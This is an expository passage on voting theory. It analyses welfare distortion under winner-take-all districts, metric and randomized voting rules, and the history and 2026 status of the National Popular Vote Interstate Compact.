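With districts, the winner is C, the worst of the three. C wins District 1 by two votes to one and gets its weight of 3, while A and B win the other districts and get 2 each. The ratio rises to 3.9/1.4, or 2.79.

Better information about voters' values within each district would not change the result. If each district added up its voters' values and elected the candidate with the highest total, a rule called range voting, C would still carry District 1, by 1.2 to A's 1.1, and win the election. The second level uses only the names of the three district winners, so C's narrow win in District 1 counts as much as a landslide. A also gets no extra credit for District 2, where both voters place all their value on A.

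### Many candidates, many districts

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues then worked out the distortion for k districts of equal size and equal weight:

- If each district elects the candidate with the highest total value, the distortion is 1 + mk/2. No other deterministic rule inside the districts does better.
- If each district uses plurality, it is 1 + 3m²k/4.

An example with four candidates and three districts shows where the first formula comes from. Each district in this table has 100 voters, all with the same values.

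| | A | B | C | D | District winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1, value per voter | just over 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | A |
| District 2, value per voter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| District 3, value per voter | 0 | just under 0.5 | just over 0.5 | 0 | C |
| Total welfare | 25 | 175 | 75 | 25 | |

Each of the three districts elects a different candidate, so the three tie. If the tie goes to A, the winner provides a welfare of 25, while B would have provided 175. The ratio is 7, which equals 1 + 4 × 3/2.

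Plurality makes the bad case worse because A no longer needs everyone's support in District 1. Suppose each of the four candidates gets 25 votes there and A wins the tie. A's supporters value all four equally, B's supporters value only B, and the other 50 voters split their value evenly between their favorite and B. In District 3, half the voters value only B. The other half value B and C equally but vote for C, who wins the tie. A's welfare is now 6.25 and B's is 231.25, a ratio of 37.

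Both formulas grow with the number of districts because the winner may have carried only one district. This requires the districts to elect different candidates, and the construction assumes more candidates than districts. For the 50 states and Washington, DC, the construction would need at least 52 candidates, 51 of whom would carry one jurisdiction each.

A two-party election avoids this problem. Putting m = 2 and k = 51 into the plurality formula gives a valid upper limit of 154, but this is far too pessimistic because, with two candidates and equal districts, the winner must carry at least half the districts, however many there are. A serious third candidate would not bring the problem back. The winner would then carry at least a third of the districts, with at least a third of the votes in each, from people who value the winner at a third or more, so the ratio could not exceed 3 × 3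 × 3 = 27 for any number of equal districts.

Very unequal weights can produce a bad result even with two candidates. If one district has a tenth of the voters but more than half of the total weight, it decides the election alone, and the distortion under plurality is 39. No state's weight is nearly that disproportionate to its population.

### Two candidates

The two-candidate case can be calculated directly. Suppose A wins with a share s of the national vote. A's supporters value A at 0.5 or more, since their two values add up to 1 and they prefer A. The worst possibility is that they are almost indifferent, with 0.5 for each candidate, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. Per voter, A's welfare is then s/2 and B's is 1 − s/2, so

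worst ratio = (1 − s/2) / (s/2) = 2/s − 1

In a single national majority vote, the winner's share s can be barely over one half, which gives a distortion of 3. Anshelevich and colleagues open their survey with this case. With equal winner-take-all states, the winner may have little more than a quarter of the votes, so the distortion approaches 7 as the states grow in number and size. It is 6.8 for 51 large equal states. The smallest winning share that Chartier and colleagues found for 2016 was just over 21 percent, which gives a distortion of about 8.5.

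If each district elects the candidate with the higher total value but still passes on only the winner's name, the distortion can approach 3. In the worst case, A wins just over half the districts with just over half of the value in each, and B has all the value in the other districts. A then has about a quarter of the total value and B has about three quarters.

| Information used | One national count | Many equal winner-take-all districts |
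|---|---|---|
| Voters' values | 1 | 3 |
| Votes only | 3 | 7 |

If a national count adds up the value voters place on each candidate, the winner is guaranteed at least half of the total value. Counting votes instead cuts that guarantee to one quarter, and so does dividing the voters into winner-take-all districts. Doing both cuts it to one eighth, so the losing candidate can have as much as seven eighths of the total value.

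For two candidates, then, the loss from using votes and the loss from using districts are equally large in the worst case. States can reduce only the loss from districts. If they all used the proportional rule, with weights equal to the ballots cast, the result would match a national popular vote and the distortion would fall from 7 to 3. Getting below 3 would require a lottery or ballots that record how much voters care.

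In a close election, even the part of the worst-case loss due to districts is small. Donald Trump won in 2016 with 48.9 percent of the two-party vote, which gives a worst-case ratio of 3.09. If Hillary Clinton had won with her 51.1 percent, the ratio would have been 2.91.

### Inversions that raise welfare

Distortion is an upper bound on how much welfare an election can lose, whatever values the voters have. It doesn't estimate how much an election actually loses, or imply that an inversion loses any.

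In the earlier five-state example, A won with 173 votes to B's 327. If A's supporters were almost indifferent and B's cared as much as possible, B would have provided 4.8 times as much welfare as A. With the same ballots but these preference strengths reversed, A would have provided 2.1 times as much as B, so the inversion would have elected the better candidate.

In a close election, a small difference in how much the result matters to each side's voters can change which outcome produces more welfare. Clinton had 4.6 percent more votes than Trump in 2016. If the result mattered on average over 4.6 percent more to Trump's voters than to Clinton's, his victory produced more welfare than hers would have. If it mattered more to Clinton's voters, the welfare loss was larger than it would have been with equal stakes. We can't tell from the vote totals which is true. Without information about intensity,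 electing the majority's candidate still gives higher expected welfare, which is why models with equal stakes count every inversion as a loss. The earlier estimates that winner-take-all lowers average welfare by 13 to 20 percent assume equal stakes, so they are not comparable with a worst-case ratio of 7.

The ratio also depends on where the scale's zero is set. In the worst case for a national majority, the candidates are worth 0.25 and 0.75 per voter. Adding one unit to the value of every outcome for every voter would leave the gap between them unchanged but reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.4.

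Worst-case comparisons can rank voting rules oddly. Alipour and Goyal (2026) point out in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that plurality has the best possible order of distortion among deterministic rules, while Borda and Copeland, which many theorists prefer, have unbounded distortion. Borda awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, and Copeland elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head comparisons.

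Alipour and Goyal changed one assumption by letting voters sometimes rank candidates in the wrong order, more often when they value the candidates similarly. In large elections, the welfare loss under Borda and Copeland then has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of candidates, whereas the loss under plurality can be much larger when there are many candidates.

With two candidates, all three rules elect the majority's choice, but the new assumption still lowers the limit. In the worst case for a majority vote, half the voters are nearly indifferent and yet all vote for the same candidate. If they made mistakes as the model assumes, they would split about evenly, and the other candidate would win easily. When a voter who values one candidate at 1 and the other at 0 votes correctly 88 percent of the time, the limit is 2.6 instead of 3.

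### A different second stage

A district-based election can give each district's weight to its winner and elect the candidate with the most weight. In *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023) asked whether any other way of combining the district results would do better.

No deterministic method changes how fast the distortion grows. It remains proportional to m²k when districts use rankings. When they can use values, it remains proportional to mk, as long as a district elects a candidate whom all its voters like best whenever there is one.

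In the argument for values, k districts name k different candidates. A deterministic second stage receives only those names and must pick one of them, say A, every time it receives them. A's district may have been almost indifferent among all m candidates, while every other district may have valued its own winner at just over half and the same runner-up, X, at just under half. X carries no district and so can't win, but X's welfare is 1 + m(k − 1)/2 times A's. With four candidates and three districts, the ratio is 5.

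With two candidates and equal districts, the usual second stage, which elects whoever carried more districts, is already the best deterministic one. Any other would sometimes elect the candidate who carried fewer districts, and that candidate could have an even lower share of the vote than the usual rule allows a winner to have.

### Drawing one ballot at random

Lotteries can do better when judged by the average welfare over all possible draws. The simplest picks a district at random and elects its winner. If districts use values, the distortion is at most k, regardless of the number of candidates. This bound holds because each district has a 1/k chance of being picked, and its winner is at least as good for that district as any other candidate.

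If districts use plurality, however, picking a district at random doesn't improve the order of the distortion, at least when ties always follow a fixed order of candidates. The lottery has to start inside the districts:

1. Each district draws one of its ballots at random and names that voter's first choice.
2. A second draw picks one district, with a probability equal to its share of all voters. The candidate it named wins.

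Consider a voter in a district that has n_d of the country's n voters. The chance that this voter's ballot decides the election is

(n_d / n) × (1 / n_d) = 1/n

District size cancels out, so every voter in the country has the same chance of being picked, as if someone had drawn a single ballot from one national pile. The district borders therefore have no effect.

In the seven-voter example, this lottery elects B with probability 3/7 and A and C with probability 2/7 each, with or without districts. Average welfare is 2.24, so the ratio is 1.74, compared with 2.29 for a single plurality vote and 2.79 for plurality voting with districts. By the same kind of calculation as before, the worst ratio in a two-candidate election is about 1.52, compared with 3 for a national majority vote.

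Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove that the cancellation works for a family of lotteries that draw a voter and elect that voter's first, second or later choice with fixed probabilities. One of these lotteries has a distortion of roughly the square root of m, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is close to the best possible for any rule based on rankings. None of them gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences.

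If a president were chosen by drawing one ballot at random, a candidate with 35 percent of the votes would win about one time in three, and in a close race the popular-vote loser would win almost half the time. The Electoral College has produced only four undisputed inversions since 1828. The lottery scores well on distortion because it gives the minority a chance to win in case it cares far more about the outcome, but this also leads to many more inversions.

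### Experiments with joke ratings

Both papers on distributed voting also measured losses on real ratings from the Jester dataset, in which about 70,000 people rated jokes from −10 to 10. The researchers took the eight jokes with the most ratings, drew 100 people at random, and rescaled each person's ratings to be nonnegative and add up to 1. They divided the people into districts, held the election, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

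The losses were small when districts were random. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found that the average ratio under plurality was 3.7 percent higher with five districts than with none, and 6.4 percent higher with 25. In the later experiment, the ratio rose by only 1.7 percent with 25 districts. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris also ran 500 elections on each of three sets of artificial values.

The table shows average ratios for one national count and for 25 equal districts. Under the two deterministic rules, the winner was the joke or candidate that carried the most districts.

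| Source of values | Highest total value: one count | 25 districts | Plurality: one count | 25 districts | Random first choice: one count | 25 districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke ratings | 1 | 1.022 | 1.049 | 1.067 | 1.135 | 1.133 |
| Artificial, evenly spread | 1 | 1.031 | 1.038 | 1.056 | 1.079 | 1.077 |
| Artificial, mostly near 0 or 1 | 1 | 1.054 | 1.086 | 1.124 | 1.140 | 1.148 |
| Artificial, mostly small | 1 | 1.042 | 1.032 | 1.069 | 1.118 | 1.116 |

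Districts raised the average loss under both deterministic rules but barely changed it under the lottery, as the theory predicts. The lottery still did worse than plurality in every row, even with 25 districts, because people's tastes were similar enough that the most popular option was usually close to the best one, and a random draw often picked something else. Although its distortion has no finite limit, Borda had the smallest losses of any ranking-based rule on the joke ratings, at 1.007 with a single count and 1.031 with 25 districts.

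These averages probably understate the effect of districts in real elections. Random districts resemble one another, whereas the voters of Wyoming and California differ systematically, and the number of wasted votes depends on such differences.

In the earlier paper, the researchers also looked for bad districts by trying 100 random divisions of each group of 100 people and keeping the one with the largest loss. When every district had the same weight, the average ratio under plurality rose from 1.05 without districts to 5.03 with two and 4.81 with five. Under range voting, it rose from 1 without districts to 4.82 with two and 4.60 with five.

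Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the later results. On the same eight jokes, a lottery that ignores the ratings half the time had an average ratio of 1.17, so most of the jokes must have been nearly as good as the best. A fivefold loss would require the districts to elect an exceptionally bad joke in sample after sample. The direction of the effect is plausible, since picking the worst of 100 maps will give larger losses, but its size needs confirmation.

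### Drawing districts for the best candidate

A well-intentioned mapmaker might draw district lines to help the best candidate win. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues studied when this is possible if all districts must have the same number of voters but may otherwise include any voters.

Under range voting, it can be impossible to draw districts that elect the best candidate. For example, suppose three voters value A at 0.65 and B at 0.35, and three others value C at 0.65 and B at 0.35. B is the best candidate, with a total of 2.1 against 1.95 for each rival. However the voters are divided into two districts of three, at least two voters in each district share a favorite. That favorite gets at least 1.3 in the district while B gets 1.05, so B loses both districts. The paper proves that such cases exist for any number of districts from two up.

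The same problem can arise with only two candidates. Suppose one voter values B at 1 and five others value A at 0.55 and B at 0.45. B has the higher total value, 3.25 to 2.75, but if the voters are split into three districts of two, B can win only the first voter's district.

Even when a suitable map exists, finding it can be very hard. The paper shows that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof starts with an old puzzle, which is to split a list of numbers into two groups of equal size with equal sums, and turns it into a districting problem. Each number becomes one voter's value for the best candidate, who needs to carry two districts and can do so only if the numbers in each add up to exactly half the total. A fast way to draw the districts would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

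That proof covers elections with at least five districts, or with any number of districts if there are no more voters than candidates. It establishes only a weak form of hardness, because the puzzle is manageable when the numbers have few digits. It therefore isn't evidence that mapmakers with ordinary data would find the problem intractable.

Under plurality, the task is easy if the aim is to elect the candidate with the most votes nationwide. The mapmaker spreads each candidate's supporters as evenly as possible, so that vote shares in every district are close to the national shares. In the five-state example, each new district would have 65 or 66 supporters of B among its 100 voters, and B would win all five instead of two. The task is much harder for real districts because they have to follow geography. The paper cites earlier work showing that the problem becomes NP-hard when voters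 must use the nearest ballot box.

Under plurality, well-drawn districts can undo the loss from districting, but not the loss from counting votes instead of values. Suppose there are m voters and m candidates, and each candidate is one voter's favorite. The votes don't distinguish the candidates, so any of them might win, however the districts are drawn. The winner's only supporter may value all the candidates equally, while another candidate is worth half or more to every other voter. The ratio is then 1 + m²/2.

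## 2021 to 2025: welfare loss when preferences are distances

The limits for districts grow so quickly with the number of candidates partly because the model lets voters value candidates in almost any pattern. A newer line of research rules out many of these patterns by treating political disagreement as distance. Voters and candidates are points on a left-to-right scale or in a space with a dimension for each issue. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest, and each voter's welfare loss is the distance to the winner. Distortion is now the worst-case ratio of the total loss under the winner to the lowest total loss under any candidate.

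Distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose one voter has a cost of 0 for A and 0.01 for B, while another has a cost of 100 for A and 0 for B. If A wins the tie, the total cost is 100 instead of 0.01. But these costs can't be distances. The first voter's costs would put A and B at most 0.01 apart, so the second voter couldn't be at distance 0 from B and 100 from A.

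### Two candidates

Place A and B one unit apart, and let A win with a share s of all votes.

1. Each of A's supporters is at least half a unit from B, or they would be closer to B than to A. B's average cost is therefore at least s/2.
2. A costs A's own supporters no more than B does. A costs everyone else at most one unit more than B, because they could reach A by way of B. A's average cost therefore exceeds B's by at most 1 − s.
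3. The ratio of A's cost to B's is at most 1 + (1 − s)/(s/2), which equals 2/s − 1.

With two candidates, this formula gives the same limit as in the value-based model. The ratio reaches this limit when A's supporters are all midway between the candidates and everyone else is at B. The limit is again 3 for a national majority vote and nearly 7 for many equal winner-take-all states.

The switch to distances matters when more candidates run. None of the three steps depends on the number of other candidates, so the formula still holds if s is the share of voters who prefer the winner to the best candidate. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) gives a three-candidate example in which the first choice of three voters in five has a worst ratio of 7/3, which matches the formula for s = 3/5. But in the value-based model, each extra candidate lowers the minimum value that a supporter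 must place on the winner.

Plurality voting still does badly when there are many candidates. If the winner has 1/m of the votes, the limit is 2m − 1, which grows with the number of candidates m, though much more slowly than m². In a presidential election with three serious candidates and equal states, the winner must win more than half the states, with at least a third of the vote in each. That is at least a sixth of all votes, which gives a limit of 11. Rules that use voters' full rankings can avoid this growth.

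### Four ways to add up distances

In *Approximate mechanism design for distributed facility location*, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2020) studied equal districts on a line. In their rule, each district names the candidate closest to its median voter, and the median of the named candidates wins. This rule has a distortion of 7. Using examples with only two candidates, they proved that no deterministic two-stage rule based on rankings does better, however it counts ballots within states or combines state results. The lowest achievable distortion falls to 3 only if districts can use their voters' exact positions.

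Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2021), in *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice*, extended this work to any space and to districts of different sizes. They also considered four ways of measuring a candidate's cost, which differ in whether they take the average or the maximum at each level. Suppose a candidate's distances from the voters are as follows:

| District | Distances | Average | Maximum |
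|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 6 | 3 | 6 |

- The average of averages is 2.5.
- The average of maximums is 4.5.
- The maximum of averages is 3, the cost to the worse-served district.
- The maximum of maximums is 6, the cost to the worst-off voter.

The average of averages differs from the average over all six voters, which is 2.67, because it weights both districts equally even though their sizes differ. Applied to the states, it would give each Wyoming resident about 68 times the weight of a Californian. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that their results also hold for the average over all voters if the second stage weights each district by its size, which electoral votes do only roughly.

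### Combining two rules

Their main theorem gives a limit for any pair of rules. If the rule within districts has distortion α and the rule across districts has distortion β, then the whole procedure has a distortion of at most

α + β + αβ

For the average of averages, the proof uses the triangle inequality twice:

1. A voter's distance to the national winner is at most the distance to the district's choice plus the distance from there to the national winner.
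2. The first part averages at most α times the best candidate's cost, because that is what the district rule guarantees.
3. The second part averages at most β times the average distance from the districts' choices to the best candidate.
4. The distance from a district's choice to the best candidate is at most a voter's distance to the one plus the same voter's distance to the other. These average at most α + 1 times the best candidate's cost.

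Adding up gives α + β(α + 1).

If both stages can use exact distances, α and β are 1 and the limit is 3. If they have only rankings, α can be 3. In *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020), Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule with a distortion of 3, the lowest possible for a deterministic rule with a single count. It elects a candidate for whom voters can be paired so that each likes that candidate at least as much as their partner's favorite. Such a candidate always exists, and with two candidates the rule is majority voting.

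In the second stage, each district's choice counts as a voter whose favorite is at distance zero, which lowers β to 2 and makes the limit 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. On a line, the median of the districts' choices minimizes the total distance to them, so β is 1 and the limit is 7, as before.

Unlike the Electoral College, this second stage takes into account how each state's winner ranks all the other candidates. It can also elect someone who carried no state. If the president must have carried at least one district, the theorem's limit for rankings rises from 11 to 19. These differences don't arise when there are only two candidates.

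### Better rules on a line

Anshelevich and colleagues showed that the best possible distortion on a line is between 2 + √5 (about 4.24) and 5 for two of the cost measures, the average of maximums and the maximum of averages. *Tight Distortion Bounds for Distributed Single-Winner Metric Voting on a Line* (Voudouris, 2023) gives rules that achieve the lower bound for both.

For the average of maximums, the rule selects the favorite candidate of each district's rightmost voter. The winner is the selected candidate a fraction (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2 percent, of the way from the left. Let D be the distance between this winner and the best candidate.

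If the best candidate is to the left of the winner, consider the 61.8 percent of districts that named the winner or someone farther right. The rightmost voter in each is closer to the winner than to the best candidate, and so is at least D/2 from the best candidate. The best candidate's cost is therefore at least 0.309D. The winner's cost is at most D higher, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/0.309 = 4.24.

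If the best candidate is to the right, then in at least 38.2 percent of districts the rightmost voter, and therefore every voter, is closer to the winner. Those districts lose nothing, and the others lose at most D each. The best candidate's cost is at least 0.191D, so the ratio is at most 1 + 0.618/0.191, which is again 4.24. Choosing the median district instead would give limits of 5 and 3 in the two cases, and moving the cutoff left makes the two limits equal.

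For the maximum of averages, Voudouris reverses the two stages. Each district nominates the favorite candidate of the voter 38.2 percent of the way from its left end, and the rightmost nominee wins.

Either rule would be strange in a two-party election. Under the first, the left-wing candidate would need unanimous support in about 38 percent of the states to win. Under the second, the right-wing candidate would win the presidency with about 62 percent of the vote in any one state. Both rules treat the two sides very differently in order to guard against the worst outcome for a few voters or one district.

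### The 2025 bounds

*Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) improved three of the deterministic limits for general spaces and derived the first limits for lotteries. In the table, k is the number of districts and n is the number of voters. A range means that the best possible distortion lies within it.

| Cost measure | Deterministic, 2021 | Deterministic, 2025 | Deterministic, on a line | Random second stage | Both stages random |
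|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of averages | 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 | 7 | 5 − 2/k | 3 − 2/n with equal districts |
| Average of maximums | 4.24 to 11 | 4.24 to 7 | 4.24 | 3 | 3 − 2/n to 3 |
| Maximum of averages | 4.24 to 5 | 5 | 4.24 | 5 | 3 |
| Maximum of maximums | 3 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The drop from 11 to 7 for the average of maximums comes from a tighter bound on the distance between a district's choice and the nationally best candidate. If a district never chooses a candidate when all its voters prefer the same other candidate, then at least one of its voters likes its choice at least as much as the nationally best candidate. The distance between the two candidates is therefore at most twice that voter's distance to the best one, and so at most twice the largest such distance in the district. The earlier proof allowed a factor of four.

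For the maximum of maximums, electing the favorite of one arbitrary voter achieves the best possible limit of 3. This measure is a poor guide to designing an election because it ranks a dictatorship among the best rules.

The new lower bound of 5 for the maximum of averages relies on ties, which a deterministic rule must break in every evenly split district. Four candidates form six pairs, so at least one candidate, C, loses two ties, say to X and Y. Suppose C is two units from each of them, and there are two districts with two voters each. In the first, one voter is at C and the other is midway between C and X. The second is the same with Y in place of X. X wins the first district and Y wins the second. C's average distance is 0.5 in both districts, but X's is 2.5 in the second and Y's is 2.5 in the first. The fourth candidate is as bad as X and Y, and the second stage can't reliably distinguish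 this candidate from C using the rankings from X and Y. The ratio can therefore be 5.

With a random second stage, the same limit of 5 applies even on a line. Voudouris's 4.24 is consistent with this because it applies to rules that also use the order of voters and candidates along the line, whereas Abam and colleagues assume that rules use only rankings.

### What lotteries gain

In a random second stage, each district picks its candidate by the pairing rule, and a random draw then picks the district whose candidate wins. For the average of averages, this lowers the limit from at least 7 to 5 − 2/k with k districts, or 4.96 with 51. In the two-candidate case where the ratio approaches 7, A barely carries half the states, so the random draw elects A only half the time and the ratio falls to 4.

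The lottery's worst case is a lopsided election. Suppose one of the k districts splits evenly and A wins the tie. A's supporters there are midway between the candidates, and every other voter in the country is at B. The lottery elects A with probability 1/k, which makes the expected total distance between voters and the winner 5 − 2/k times what it would be if B were certain to win. Electing the candidate who wins the most districts would choose B, with no welfare loss.

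If the first stage also draws a random ballot, the limit falls to just under 3. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) reports that the lowest distortion a lottery can achieve in a single national count is between about 2.1126 and 2.1372. Districts can therefore add to the loss even when both stages are random.

Districts can increase welfare loss by eliminating compromise candidates. Suppose each district has one voter, who is one unit from a local favorite, one unit from a compromise candidate, and three units from every other district's favorite. If every voter ranks the local favorite first, no district chooses the compromise candidate, so a draw among the districts' choices can't elect that candidate. With many districts, the winner is on average almost three times as far from voters as the compromise candidate. A similar arrangement in Euclidean space gives a ratio of about 2.24, so part of the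 loss depends on using a non-Euclidean space.

### Applying the limits to a presidential election

Of these measures, the average distance over all voters is the closest to social welfare. The rule closest to the Electoral College is a majority vote in each state followed by a deterministic, weighted count of the states. With two candidates, this measure and rule have the same limits as in the value-based model, which are nearly 7 for equal states and about 8.5 with the states' actual weights in 2016. The unresolved range from 7 to 11 matters only with more than two candidates.

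Low turnout could raise the limit further, because the theorems assume that everyone votes. If three in five people vote and nonvoters' interests also count, a winner with a quarter of the votes has the support of only 15 percent of the population, and the formula gives a limit of 12.3. But people who see little difference between the candidates may be the most likely to stay home. The survey by Anshelevich and colleagues describes a model in which voters may abstain if they are nearly indifferent or too far from their favorite. The worst case for majority voting depends on the votes of nearly indifferent people, so it is less likely if they abstain.

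The model also assumes that voters at the same distance from the winner lose the same amount of welfare, even if some care far more about politics than others. It leaves out qualities such as competence or honesty, which voters may want in a candidate whatever their own position.

Finally, the theorems take the candidates as given, but parties choose their nominees. The survey covers one alternative, in which two candidates are random members of the electorate. The distortion of a national majority vote is then between 1.5 and 2 instead of 3. Real nominees are not random, and distortion compares the winner only with the other candidates on the ballot. If two parties nominate candidates at opposite ends of a line and every voter is at the midpoint, the distortion is 1 because both candidates are equally far from the voters, even though a centrist would have been at distance zero from all of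 them.

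## 2006 to November 2026: the National Popular Vote compact

Winner-take-all is each state's best choice whatever the others do, so states that want a different system have to change their rules together. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact commits its members to giving all their electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once they hold at least 270 electoral votes between them. Robert Bennett, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed coordinated state laws in 2001, and the computer scientist John Koza and others launched the campaign for the compact in February 2006.

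### What members agree to do

A state joins by enacting the compact's text as state law. Under the version in the New York State Senate's *Adoption and text of compact*, a presidential election would work as follows:

1. Every member holds a statewide popular vote for president.
2. Each member's chief election official adds up the votes for each ticket in all 50 states and Washington, DC, including those outside the compact.
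3. The ticket with the largest total is the national winner, even if it has less than half of the votes.
4. Each member appoints the winning ticket's electors, even if another ticket carried the state.

If two tickets tie nationally, each member state appoints the electors of the ticket that won that state. If the national winner has no electors in a member state, perhaps because the winner wasn't on the ballot there, the winner may name them.

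Member states must finish their own counts at least six days before the electors meet and send them to the other members within 24 hours. Their officials must accept as conclusive any official count that a state completes by the federal deadline. In 2028 the electors meet on December 19, so members would have until December 13 to finish counting, which is 36 days after the election.

The compact governs an election only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on July 20 of that year, six months before the presidential term ends. A member may leave at any time, but a withdrawal during those six months takes effect only after the next term has begun. Maine's law, *Election of the President of the United States by Popular Vote* (Maine Legislature, 2024), also requires the secretary of state to notify the governor and legislative leaders when the compact starts or stops governing the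 appointment of electors.

In the two-level formula, members with a total weight of W add W × sign(A's national popular lead) to A's electoral lead. When W is at least 270, the other states together have at most 268 votes and can't reverse the result.

### Why the threshold matters

If a state acting alone gave its electors to the national winner, the change would matter only when the state and the nation preferred different candidates, and it would then help the candidate most of the state's voters had opposed. The compact's threshold removes this disadvantage of acting first. Maryland became the first member in 2007 and has used winner-take-all in every election since.

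The threshold also changes the incentive to leave. If the members hold 283 votes and a state with ten returns to winner-take-all, the others still hold 273, so the national popular vote still decides the election and the state gains nothing. If its departure took the total below 270, every member would go back to its ordinary rule. Either way, the state can't gain by keeping winner-take-all while the others give it up, which was the temptation in the dilemma between states. It can only choose between a national popular vote and the present system.

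### Compacts that take effect at once

In 2013, Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour proposed a plan without a threshold, which would bind each state as soon as it signed. *Exploring the Effects on the Electoral College of National and Regional Popular Vote* (De Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) studies two versions of this idea for 51 equal states.

In the regional version, member states add up only their own voters' ballots and give all their electoral votes to the winner of that count. Charles Schumer, then a New York congressman, proposed such a pact between New York and Texas in the 1990s. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows its effect under the random voting model. Voting power is scaled so that every voter has 100 when all states use winner-take-all separately.

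| Members of the regional compact | Voter in a member state | Voter elsewhere | Average voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 98 | 100 |
| 10 | 248 | 33 | 75 |
| 14 | 233 | 8 | 70 |
| 26 | 175 | 0 | 89 |
| 33 | 155 | 0 | 100 |
| 51 | 125 | n/a | 125 |

With ten members, a voter's chance of deciding the regional count is about a third of the chance of deciding a single state. But the bloc decides the national result 88 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for one state. A bloc of ten, about 1.4 times the square root of the number of states, is the best size for its members. The same rule gives the size of Gelman's best voting bloc, with voters in place of states.

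Under random voting, average voting power is also a measure of welfare, so a ten-state compact makes the country a quarter worse off by this standard. The loss disappears only when 64 percent of the states join. Once L of K states form a majority, they decide every election. Each member's voters then have power proportional to 1/√L, and there are L such states, so total power is proportional to √L. Under ordinary winner-take-all it is proportional to √(2K/π). The two are equal when

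L/K = 2/π ≈ 0.64

which means 33 states out of 51.

The number 2/π is r², where r is the correlation between a state's margin and the sign of that margin. The same correlation determines how often inversions happen. Under the uniform margin model, r² is 3/4, so by the same reasoning 39 states would have to join. In the simulations, a regional compact of 13 or 14 states raised the inversion rate above 30 percent in both models. The rate did not return to its original level until about 34 states had joined under random voting and about 40 under uniform margins.

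The national version, in which members follow the whole country's vote, instead benefits outsiders from the start, because their votes influence both their own state's electors and the national count that determines the members' electors. Members are worse off than before until about five states have joined. With ten members, inversions almost vanish, because the loser of the popular vote would have to carry 26 of the other 41 states to win, and total welfare is nearly as high as under a direct vote.

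These results depend on states having no lasting party preference. Hillary Clinton carried all 18 states that now belong to the compact, along with Washington, DC. If they had followed the national vote in 2016 without waiting for the compact's members to hold an electoral majority, she would have gained one electoral vote, from Maine's second district, and still lost. In 2024 the same rule would have moved 221 electoral votes from Kamala Harris to Donald Trump. The real compact's threshold is therefore essential for Democratic states, regardless of the symmetric model's results for small compacts.

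### The first 222 votes

Republicans supported the compact in several states before 2016. It passed the Oklahoma Senate in 2014 and the Arizona House in 2016, both under Republican control, but neither state enacted it. After Trump's first victory, Gallup found that 19 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents favored a popular vote for president, down from 54 percent in 2011. All current members are Democratic-led, according to *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College* (Greene, 2026).

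Colorado's voters approved membership in 2020 with 52 percent of the vote. In 2004, only 35 percent had backed dividing the state's electoral votes. The compact didn't require Colorado to give up its bloc before other states did, which may explain part of the difference, though the state had also become more Democratic. Virginia joined in April 2026 with 13 electoral votes. That brought the total to 222, held by 18 states and Washington, DC, which is 48 short of the 270 needed for the compact to take effect.

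### Five states with 61 votes

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats held the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature in five states outside the compact: Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona, Wisconsin and Nevada. If all five joined, the compact would have 283 electoral votes, as Pantazi (2026) points out in *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028*.

| State | Electoral votes | Compact's total if only the other four joined |
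|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 19 | 264 |
| Michigan | 15 | 268 |
| Arizona | 11 | 272 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 273 |
| Nevada | 6 | 277 |

If no other state joins, Pennsylvania and Michigan are both necessary. Together they would bring the total to 256, and the remaining 14 votes would have to come from any two of the other three states. A list by Stephen Wolf of The Downballot, *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact members and potential members*, also rates Alaska as a possible member by 2028. With Alaska's three votes, the compact could reach 270 without Michigan, since the other four states and Alaska would bring the total to 271, but Pennsylvania would still be necessary.

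If all five had been members in 2024, Trump would have won by 533 electoral votes to 5 instead of 312 to 226. Harris would have kept only New Hampshire's four votes and the one from Omaha. The electoral vote margin would have been almost no guide to how close the election was.

National Popular Vote (2026) says the compact could reach 270 electoral votes during 2027. It must do so by July 20, 2028, to govern the next presidential election. The 2030 census will then change how electoral votes are divided among the states before the 2032 election. A compact with only 272 or 273 votes could then fall below 270 and lapse even if no member left. Three members, California, New York and Illinois, each lost a House seat after the 2020 census.

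Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has spoken in favor, saying that "the national popular vote makes sense" (Riccardi and Bauer, 2026, *Electoral College changes possible after Dem wins*). On December 2, Rakich (2026) reported in *Dems in Pa. and Other States Are Open to Neutering the Electoral College* that Democrats in these states were open to the idea but faced political and legal hurdles. None of the five had joined by then.

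### Why swing states may hesitate

Full Democratic control of a state's government has not always been enough to enact the compact. Nevada's legislature passed it in 2019, but Governor Steve Sisolak, a Democrat, vetoed it, warning that it could reduce the state's influence. Legislators tried again in 2023 with a state constitutional amendment, which had to pass the legislature twice before going to the voters. Its sponsor did not seek the second vote, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Bill Analysis the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*. In Michigan, Democrats controlled the whole state government in 2023 and 2024, and a House committee approved the compact, but the legislature never enacted it.

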